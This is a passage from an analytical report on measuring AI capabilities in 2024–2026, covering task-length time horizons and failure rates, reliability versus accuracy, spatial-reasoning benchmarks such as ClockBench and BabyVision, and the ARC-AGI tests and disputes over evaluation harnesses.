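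A ratio above 3.1 means that success falls off more gradually with task length than a constant risk would predict. One possible reason is that an AI becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Ord switched to this explanation in 2026, after Fergus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the risk to change during a task. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, by Ord, concludes that AI agents probably don't have a constant half-life.

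The other possible reason is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an AI's risk of failure is constant within each task, but its half-life is 30 minutes on half the tasks and eight hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon would be 91 minutes and its 80% horizon 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. The hard tasks produce most of the early failures, so the longer tasks it completes are mostly easy ones, and its risk seems to fall with length despite being constant within each task.

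*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem is general. On METR's type of curve, any ratio of 4 or more is compatible with a constant or even rising risk within each task, so the curve alone cannot support Ord's new conclusion.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes as an AI works. If the risk is constant within each task, an AI should succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in a single attempt at a two-hour task. If it succeeds in both attempts more often than that, the risk rises during a task. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no convincing sign of a falling risk in any model. In METR's older data, the results for all five of the most capable models pointed to a rising risk. The newer data are less clear. When Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people doing,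 none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise.

The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks does not change with task length, which nobody has verified. A rising risk could also mean either that mistakes build up as an AI works or simply that long tasks are harder per minute than short ones. Zhao's paper is a preprint, and AI assistants carried out much of its mathematics, though Zhao reports checking the proofs.

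Human results are just as hard to interpret. People in METR's study succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time at 12 hours, but their success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than models at correcting their mistakes. He also noted that combining results from people with different abilities could produce the same pattern.

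### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

A direct test has to check every step an AI takes in a task. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task so simple that planning and knowledge hardly mattered. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

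Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but they soon made mistakes. For Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters and the best in this experiment, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its error rate were constant, that would mean roughly 95% accuracy per turn, well below its accuracy at the start. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, whereas people usually get better at a task with practice.

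Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers to see why accuracy fell. When the earlier answers were all correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, so a long history lowers accuracy even without mistakes in it. The more wrong answers they put into the history, the further accuracy fell, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

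Larger models kept their totals correct for many more turns, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct. But they still did worse when the history contained errors, and asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve this problem.

Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were right or wrong. One explanation is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Another is that they worked out each turn afresh, without referring to earlier answers in their written reasoning. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that did not reason, but this isn't always possible in a real job, which often requires remembering what happened before.

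Some of the strongest models of 2025 were also tested on how many numbers they could add in a single response with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, an 18-fold range among leading models released within a few months of each other. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in every 10,000 steps. However, several copies of a model could add up parts of the list separately, so this is not a long task in METR's sense. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of AI agents, but a mistake in a running total is unusually hard to recover from, whereas a programmer who breaks something can see the error message and fix it.

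### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

GPT-5 succeeded every time on some tasks of about two hours and failed every time on others, and METR's data show the same tendency across models. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. That would have happened in only about 60% of cases if the attempts were independent and task length determined the chance of success.

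Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, which makes repeated success more likely than it would otherwise be. In a 2026 preprint that Zhao cites, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated horizons for succeeding four times out of four and found them 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizons. They would be four times shorter if the risk of failure were constant and the same for all tasks. But the same consistency means that retrying a failed task seldom works.

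*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) found that reliability improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Reliability improved moderately on 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and hardly at all on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark. Models attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail and asked the models how confident they were.

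The improvement was uneven too. Newer models broke fewer rules in customer service, and their stated confidence matched their success rates more closely. Most models coped well when tools failed, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions. On GAIA, newer models were no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the latest were worse. That matters for unsupervised work, because an employer who can't check everything needs to know which results are doubtful.

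Part of the slow improvement may come from how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. For each task, they use

outcome consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

A model that fails all five attempts at a task scores 1 for consistency, the same as one that succeeds every time. If a newer model succeeds in four of the five, its score falls to 0.36, though it is clearly more useful. An improving model will pass through this inconsistent stage on many tasks. The formula deliberately separates consistency from ability, so a low score doesn't mean that the model has become less capable.

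### Do larger models fail more consistently?

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between attempts. Given the formula they use for consistency, some small models may also score well because they fail the same tasks every time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, avoid this problem by looking only at errors. They split a model's total error into two parts:

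error = bias² + variance

A model's error combines bias, which repeats across attempts (as when the model always chooses the same wrong answer), and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence here means the share of total error that comes from variance, usually estimated from at least 30 attempts at each question.

In multiple-choice questions, programming and safety tests, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question also had more inconsistent errors than shorter ones, even though they were about as accurate. This suggests the pattern isn't only due to harder questions needing more reasoning.

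Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models failed more consistently on easy questions but tended to fail less consistently on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors in total. A larger model can therefore be more "incoherent", meaning that variance makes up a larger share of its error, and still be less likely to make an unpredictable mistake. For example, if a small model has an error of 0.40 and a quarter of it is variance, its inconsistent part is 0.10. A larger model with an error of 0.10, half of it variance, has an inconsistent part of only 0.05.

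Inconsistent errors are easier to remove than consistent ones by running more copies of a model. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Copies could vote on a diagnosis or a calculation, but not on a payment or a file deletion that one of them has already carried out.

The newest model Hägele and colleagues tested was Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025. They found that size alone did not make failures consistent in the models of that time, but later training may have changed this.

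### Running a business for a simulated year

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, tests whether an AI agent can keep to one goal for a long time, which repeating a task five times doesn't show. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is very simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over long runs. The test isolates long-term coherence fairly well, since an agent that can do each part once should in principle be able to keep doing it.

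Mistakes in a business also have delayed effects. An agent that orders too much stock today has less cash next month, although it may still recover. The assumption that any mistake ruins the whole task therefore doesn't fit this kind of work.

Later tests have made the job longer and more complicated. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents run one machine each and compete with one another. Other researchers have built simulated supermarkets and online shops. *AutoVend* spreads the work over several sites and examines how performance changes with business size and over time.

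These tests usually score agents by how much money they make, which depends on both coherence and commercial skill. A cautious agent that stays coherent could earn less than a more commercially skilled one that becomes incoherent in the final month. *AutoVend* similarly argues that the final result gives little indication of why an agent succeeded or failed. The deterioration in the original test occurred in models from early 2025 or before, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

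There is less evidence of progress in learning during long work. This matters because an agent that keeps repeating its mistakes is less useful than its early performance would suggest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers. By July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that the models learned from experience. This fits with the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which long-term memory is missing.

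### Tests are running out of long tasks

METR's test can no longer reliably measure the best models. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those, while the rest have estimated times. If a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, its 50% horizon lies beyond nearly all the data, and small changes in the results or the curve can move it by many hours. METR therefore calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. It added this warning in May 2026 with its result for Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on its chart, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

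Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about three hours. METR has more tasks around that length, so the 80% horizon may now be the better guide to progress. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. A few broken tasks could also distort a 99% horizon, since even a highly capable model would appear to fail them.

Nguyen and Fithian add that the present trend may not hold for longer tasks. For AI, 40-hour tasks could be barely harder than 20-hour tasks or much harder, and the existing data cannot show which.

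Epoch AI and METR have developed a much longer coding test, MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The models work without help for weeks at a time, and by July 2026 the best had scored 56%, according to Epoch AI. The score suggests that the best models can make real progress on some very large projects without human guidance.

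The weeks in MirrorCode are the AI's working time, so the result is not a time horizon of several weeks. An existing program also gives the AI an unusually clear goal. Someone building a new product has to decide what it should do and may change their mind when customers try it. MirrorCode provides little evidence about whether a model could keep up as the goal changes.

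## Is spatial reasoning catching up?

Spatial reasoning is the ability to work out where things are, which way they face and how they would look or move if something changed. People use it to read the angle of a clock hand, picture an object from behind or combine several views of a room into one layout. Predicting where a rolling ball will end up is a closely related skill, though people who are good at one aren't always good at the other. The cognitive profiles of 2025 and 2026 suggested that AI models were weak at spatial reasoning, though ADeLe's profiles came only from written questions.

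Models that learn mainly from text start with a disadvantage, because people seldom write down exactly where things are. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, note that even people can't easily describe the exact size and position of a circle on a blank canvas. Models that accept pictures usually have a separate vision encoder that converts the picture into numbers for the language model. In most of these systems, the encoder processes the picture without access to the question, so it can't focus on the part the question is about.

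### Counting crossings in 2024

In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got about half the questions right on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner noted that the same models nonetheless struggled to tell whether two lines cross once or twice. She guessed that her three-year-old, whom she hadn't tested, would be able to do it within a year.

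Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues measured this difficulty with 1,800 pictures of two coloured lines, each with a single bend, that crossed zero, one or two times. Guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4o was right 41.6% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 66.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75.4%. The researchers assumed that people would score 100%. The best of these three models was usually right, but not reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a slightly later model, reached 85.4%.

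### Is the problem seeing or reasoning?

A model can get a question about a picture wrong because it misread the picture or because it drew the wrong conclusion from what it saw. To separate these causes, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues changed the pictures and kept the questions the same. Most models were bad at counting overlapping circles. When the researchers moved the circles apart, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted them correctly in at least 96% of the pictures. The models could count, so the overlap must have caused most of their mistakes.

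Gemini 1.5 Pro gained less from the extra space. When it miscounted a picture with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time, probably because the Olympic logo was so common in its training data.

In another experiment, researchers studied two small open models by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the vision encoder's outputs, to tell whether two circles overlapped and how many times two lines crossed. The probe was right at least 99.47% of the time on both tasks. The encoder's output therefore contained the information, but the language model failed to turn it into the right answer.

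This is good evidence that the failure can lie between seeing and reasoning, but it covers only two very easy tasks. The probe was also trained on exactly the question it had to answer, while the language model was not. But a comparison within one model family supports the same conclusion. Two versions of LLaVA-OneVision had identical vision encoders, and the one with a 72-billion-parameter language model was much better at naming a circled letter than the one with a half-billion-parameter model.

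More time to think, which should help if the language model is simply reasoning too hastily, made little difference in two comparisons. On the seven tasks in the 2024 study, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasoned at length averaged 71.6%, against 72.8% for the ordinary version. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a small benefit on a different set of visual puzzles, where the reasoning version of the open model Qwen3-VL scored 22.2% and the ordinary version 19.5%.

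Chen and colleagues think the trouble comes from reasoning about pictures in words. In one of their examples, Gemini 3 Pro had to follow three tangled lines from pieces of rubbish to the right bins. It described each route in detail but switched from one line to another where they crossed, so it swapped two of the bins. A person would follow the line by eye without describing it.

If words are the obstacle, models that can draw the answer might do better. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving image generators 280 adapted puzzles. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3% overall but none of the mazes. Drawing alone is clearly not enough yet, but the result doesn't refute the idea that words are the obstacle, because the generators are different models and were scored differently.

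### Reading clocks

To read an analogue clock, a model has to find the hands, judge their directions and convert those into a time, according to the Madrid research centre IPTC (2026). ClockBench tests this with four questions about each of 180 clocks, which come in 36 designs. Models have to read the time, add or subtract time, turn a hand by a given angle and convert between time zones. When the benchmark launched in 2025, five people scored 89.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 11 models, scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*.

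A later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, gives slightly different scores for the same models, so only scores from the same leaderboard should be compared closely. On this one, people score 90.7%, GPT-4o (from 2024) 5.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 18.9% and its successor Gemini 3 Pro 28.9%. The best model is the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL, at 39.4%. Its reasoning version scores only 14.4%, although it beats the ordinary version on BabyVision.

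In Stanford's AI Index of April 2026, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to R&D World. In *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, Agarwal (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.4 and gives its score as 50.6%, a negligible difference on a test with 180 clocks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score of the models in the Index, even though its 12-hour time horizon on software tasks was one of the longest at the time. These figures predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so clock reading may have improved since.

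### Puzzles for small children

BabyVision is a broader test, with 388 questions that need hardly any language. Models have to find matching patterns, follow lines, count stacked blocks or work out how a folded sheet of paper will look. Sixteen adults with university degrees scored 94.1%.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 20 schoolchildren in each of four age groups. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school, and 20 questions are too few for a precise comparison.

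Scores on the full test rose very quickly during 2026:

| Developer's models | January–February | June | July, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14.2% (Claude Opus 4.5) | | 90.5% (Claude Fable 5) |
| OpenAI | 34.4% (GPT-5.2) | | 88.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Moonshot AI | 33.3% (Kimi K2.5) | 68.5% (Kimi K2.6) | 85.7% (Kimi K3) |
| Google | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) | | |

The first column combines results from Chen and colleagues with a Kimi K2.5 score from *Multimodal Perception on BabyVision*, a page on Wizwand, which collects benchmark results. The June score comes from the *BabyVision* page on a similar site, LLM Stats, which doesn't include whether the model could run code. The July scores come from a table that Moonshot AI published with Kimi K3 and ProPakistani reproduced. Moonshot AI was comparing its own model with rivals, so these scores deserve some caution, although it reported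 higher scores for two rivals than for Kimi K3.

Model size alone probably explains little of the rise. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL scored 14.6% with 4 billion parameters, 13.1% with 8 billion, 17.4% with 32 billion and 22.2% with 235 billion. The largest model has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the smallest but scored less than 8 points higher.

Epoch AI's *VPCT* describes a simple physics test of 100 pictures, in which the model predicts which of three buckets a ball will land in after rolling down a series of ramps. Three volunteers got every picture right, while random guessing would score about 33%. The prompt tells the model to consider gravity, the angle of each ramp and the bounce of the ball, so it supplies much of the reasoning. A model that still chooses the wrong bucket may well have misjudged where the ramps are. Some models' scores come from a single run, so a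 difference of a few points between two models means little.

### Did the gap close as fast as on text questions?

GPQA is a useful comparison because it also has a human score. The table gives the best available scores by model release year.

| | GPQA (text) | ClockBench | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.2% | 89–91% | 94.1% |
| Models of 2024 | about 50% | 5.0% | |
| Models of 2025 | 93% | 39.4% | 49.7% |
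| Models of 2026 | | 50.1% | 90.5%, with Python |

The 2024 models scored about 31 points below humans on GPQA, and the 2025 models scored 12 points above them. Over the same period, the gap with humans on ClockBench fell from 86 points to 51, a 40% reduction. By April 2026, models had closed a little over half of the 2024 gap. Text skills reached human level much sooner, but they started much closer to it.

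The time lag gives a fairer picture of the pace. In mid-2024, the best models had about 60% of the human score on GPQA. They reached 53% on BabyVision in January 2026 and 56% on ClockBench in April, also relative to the human score. Visual skills therefore reached roughly the same level a year and a half to two years later. The test formats exaggerate the lag somewhat, because a model can get a quarter of GPQA's four-option questions right by guessing, while about two-thirds of BabyVision's questions have no options.

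It is harder to tell whether the lag has since shrunk. Models passed the human score on GPQA between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. On BabyVision, the best model was still 3.6 points short in July 2026, even with Python. If models pass the human score there by the end of 2026, the lag at human level will be between one and two and a half years, which could be shorter or longer than the lag at the lower level. Models are further from the human score on clock reading. To stay no more than two years behind GPQA, the best models would have to gain 40 points on ClockBench by the end of 2027 at the latest.

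The human baselines also differ. GPQA compares models with specialists, whereas the visual tests compare them with ordinary adults on tasks most adults find easy. If both were measured against the same people, text skills would be further ahead. Text skills have also kept improving since models passed the experts on GPQA. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September 2026. Visual skills could therefore be approaching human level while falling further behind the models' mathematics.

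### What running code adds

The July scores on BabyVision are hard to interpret because the models could write and run Python programs. A model could crop and enlarge part of a picture before examining it. It could also use code in place of visual perception, for example by comparing two shapes pixel by pixel or solving a maze with a standard search algorithm. Both methods can raise the score without any improvement in the model's own perception.

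ProPakistani's copy of the table doesn't give BabyVision scores without Python, but it gives scores with and without Python for three other visual tests: MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with pictures), CharXiv (questions about charts from scientific papers), and MathVision (mathematics problems with diagrams).

| Score without → with Python | MMMU-Pro | CharXiv | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
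| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 → 82.7 | 80.5 → 89.9 | 86.7 → 97.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.2 → 86.5 | 88.9 → 93.5 | 94.8 → 98.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 → 84.6 | 84.6 → 89.1 | 95.8 → 97.8 |

Python helped every model on every test, and on charts and diagrams it helped the weakest model most. Claude Opus 4.8 was 9 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on MathVision without Python and less than one point behind with it. A test that allows code can make models look much more alike than they are.

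The effect varied widely: Python removed 9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors on MMMU-Pro and 78% of Claude Opus 4.8's errors on MathVision. If its effect on BabyVision was somewhere in that range, Claude Fable 5 would have scored between 56% and 90% without Python. A score of 56% is only slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7% in January, while 90% would mean that models learned to see nearly as well as adults in half a year. BabyVision scores for the same model with and without Python would settle the question.

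Enlarging the picture may matter less than measuring it with a program. In the 2024 line-crossing test, models did about equally well on small and large versions of the pictures and had trouble mainly when the lines were close together. Measuring with a program would avoid that difficulty, but nobody has shown which method accounts for the gains on BabyVision.

An employer may not care whether a model reads a diagram directly or by writing a program, provided the answer is right. But writing a program takes time, and it works best on still images with clear edges. A model could rely on Python to check scanned drawings, while it would need to interpret live video of a building site directly.

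### Do the gains carry over to new tests?

Models' results on visual tests are mixed so far, even between very similar tasks. If models were acquiring a general ability to see, progress on one test should carry over to others. Two of BabyVision's categories require models to follow lines through crossings. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% in one and 13.2% in the other, while people scored 100% and 89.5%. The categories average fewer than 18 questions each, but chance is unlikely to explain a 70-point difference.

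Model rankings also vary between tests. GPT-5.2 was 15 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on BabyVision. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Vision Reasoning on Tunnel Vision, BabyVision, and TRACER-Bench* gave GPT-5.2 an overall score of 61.8 on three tests including BabyVision, ahead of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro at 56.4. People scored 98.3. Both models predate the summer's large gains, but the result shows that a lead on one spatial test needn't extend to similar tests.

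Models seem to do much better with familiar layouts. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o counted the rows and columns of an empty grid correctly 26% of the time, and 53% of the time when each cell contained a word, as in an ordinary table. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, by the blogger synthsentience, found that Claude models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels on the dial. Their accuracy fell sharply when it stopped short, as the hour hand of a clock usually does. A person who can read one kind of pointer can nearly always read the other.

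Developers can also train specifically for these tests. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 training questions by the same method used for BabyVision's test questions, and a company could easily do the same on a larger scale. It is not publicly known whether any of the July models had such training. If one did, a high score on BabyVision would be weaker evidence of its ability on visual tasks that no test covers. Conde, a researcher interviewed by IEEE Spectrum (2025) about a study of clock reading, argues for extensive training and testing on varied inputs for this reason.

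Like other new tests, new visual tests are biased towards tasks models can't do, so models would probably have scored higher at first on a random sample of visual tasks from real jobs. But a factory could learn little from any of these averages about whether a model can read its pressure gauges. It would have to test the model on its own gauges, including those with short needles.

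## Are unfamiliar problems still a weak point?

A model can't practise a rule that it has never met. People who start a new job or pick up a new game have to work out such rules from a few examples or some trial and error. The best-known AI tests of this ability are the ARC-AGI series (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), which François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. Frontier models did badly on all three versions at first, but the best now get nearly full marks on each.

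### How the tests work

ARC-AGI-1 consists of the coloured-grid puzzles that Morris and colleagues used to illustrate their jaggedness index. In a made-up example, each sample pair shows a grid before and after its largest shape turns red, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering one answer doesn't help with the next. The puzzles rely on basic ideas such as objects and counting, which limits the advantage of training on most of the internet.

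For five years, most AI methods scored below 20% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark series. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with the same format but puzzles that combine several rules. For example, a shape might turn red only if it has two holes, and then slide towards the nearest wall.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, which object it controls and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations and 55 private games for competitions, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper about an AI agent for exploring unknown environments.

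The scoring rewards players who need little experience to learn a game. For each completed level, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, compares the number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI can score at most 115% on a level, and later levels count more toward the game's total, which can't exceed 100%. If the human baseline is 20 actions, an AI scores 25% if it takes 40 actions and 1% if it takes 200. Only moves in the game count. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, so a model can compare many plans before it acts.

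ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The baseline excludes people who gave up, so an average player would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at 48%, though OpenAI has an interest in a low human score.

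### The record since 2025

The table gives leading scores at each date. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and the Standard harness is the same for every company's models.

| | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | |
| March 2026 | | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| July 2026 | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
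| September 2026 | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the March score is the best of the launch results, which were all below 1%. OpenAI's own table and ARC Prize's *Results* both list the 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

Scores rose again in the autumn. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The list doesn't include the harness used for these scores. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 Astra matches that model's result on a more generous harness, so the autumn scores shouldn't be added to the Standard column.

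### Why 99.9% is not the like-for-like score

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The harnesses differ mainly in what they carry over from earlier moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long to fit.

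Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects that comparison, which TNW had also published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not, so the gap reflects both a better model and a harness that retains information better. On the Standard harness, the top score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, which is still very fast.

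In July, OpenAI had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by retaining the model's reasoning and condensing old material. ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude such settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagreed about whether the official test had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features that Claude's interface already had. If it did, even the July scores for Sol and Claude Opus 5 were not fully comparable.

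The results at different reasoning settings give a clue about what the Standard harness measures:

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter adds more than 60 points even with reasoning off, when there is presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably comes from a fuller record of the game so far. Astra's failures on the Standard harness therefore seem to come more often from choosing badly what to write down than from being unable to work out a rule. That fits the weakness in long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5.

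The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer condition for comparing models with people, because people remember earlier moves without having to decide which ones to note. In that condition, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

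The model cost much more than a person. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered each of the 55 semi-private games once. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, plus bonuses.

### Did the skill catch up, or only the score?

Part of the improvement must be real. ARC Prize ran the semi-private games itself and did not publish them, so a model couldn't simply have memorised the solutions. Three companies had models above 97% by November, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a trick used by only one developer. Astra's notes also contain short descriptions of the objects, rules and plans in each game, much like a player's working theory.

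One of Ethan Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2, described in One Useful Thing, involved an unfamiliar problem that wasn't a puzzle. He asked the model to turn his tiny USB keyboard, which had a few light-up keys, into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set each key's colour and read input from the knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games on the first try.

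There is also evidence that success on one kind of unfamiliar problem doesn't carry over to another. In February 2026, a model scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, but a month later no frontier model that ARC Prize tested reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. That autumn, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, 83.9% and 81.7%, but scored 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses might explain part of that difference, but scores this far apart would be surprising if both tests measured one general ability to learn new rules.

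Targeted training could produce this pattern. Developers had 25 public games to practise on and a famous leaderboard to compete on. A model trained on many similar games would learn what such games usually involve, so the hidden games would have new rules but a familiar form. A more specific possibility is that models became better at reading the grids. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes results on ARC-AGI-3 to perception more than planning, and better perception would raise the score even if models were no better at learning from experience.

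Scores start low partly because of how ARC Prize designs its tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, says that every version should be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Designers who follow this rule look for weaknesses in current models, so models will score low on a new test at launch, however capable they have become overall.

For example, suppose people can easily solve 1,000 kinds of puzzle and the best model fails at 50 of them. The model would score 0% on a test made from those 50, though it can solve 95% of the full set. If next year's model fails at only 10 kinds, designers can make a new test from those 10, and the new model will score 0% at launch even though the number of kinds the best model fails at has fallen by four-fifths.

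Building a test from problems that models fail also makes progress look faster than it is. If a model goes from solving 950 of 1,000 kinds of puzzle to solving 990, its score on the full set rises by four percentage points, but its score on a test made from the 50 it first failed rises from 0% to 80%. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is therefore good evidence that a particular gap was closing, but it is a poor measure of how quickly models improved at unfamiliar problems in general.

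The difficulty of building a test that models fail may be more informative. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months on a simulated company network, without deliberately planting a route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Hacking is one of the models' strongest skills, so the result doesn't rule out failures elsewhere, but it shows that even specialists can no longer assume models will keep failing a new test.

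ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. Such a test would depart from the original aim of finding tasks that are easy for people, since most people can't do AI research. This suggests that good puzzles of the old type are getting harder to find, though Kelly and colleagues' elementary picture questions show that AI still had some simple gaps in 2026.

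### Problems without a checkable answer

The best models still have trouble with unfamiliar problems, but now mainly with those where success is hard to judge. They now do at least as well as ordinary people on short, unfamiliar problems with fixed rules and a definite goal. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a player finds out immediately when a level is complete. Many problems at work give no such signal, so someone has to judge whether the question was worth asking and whether the result is any good.

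*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, whose answers the models couldn't have read. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the unpublished papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

The authors knew the questions best, but they may have favoured their own approach. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and leading conferences reject most papers that people submit. Still, the study shows fairly clearly where the agents struggled. They could build and run experiments but did not produce research that experts in the subject would accept.

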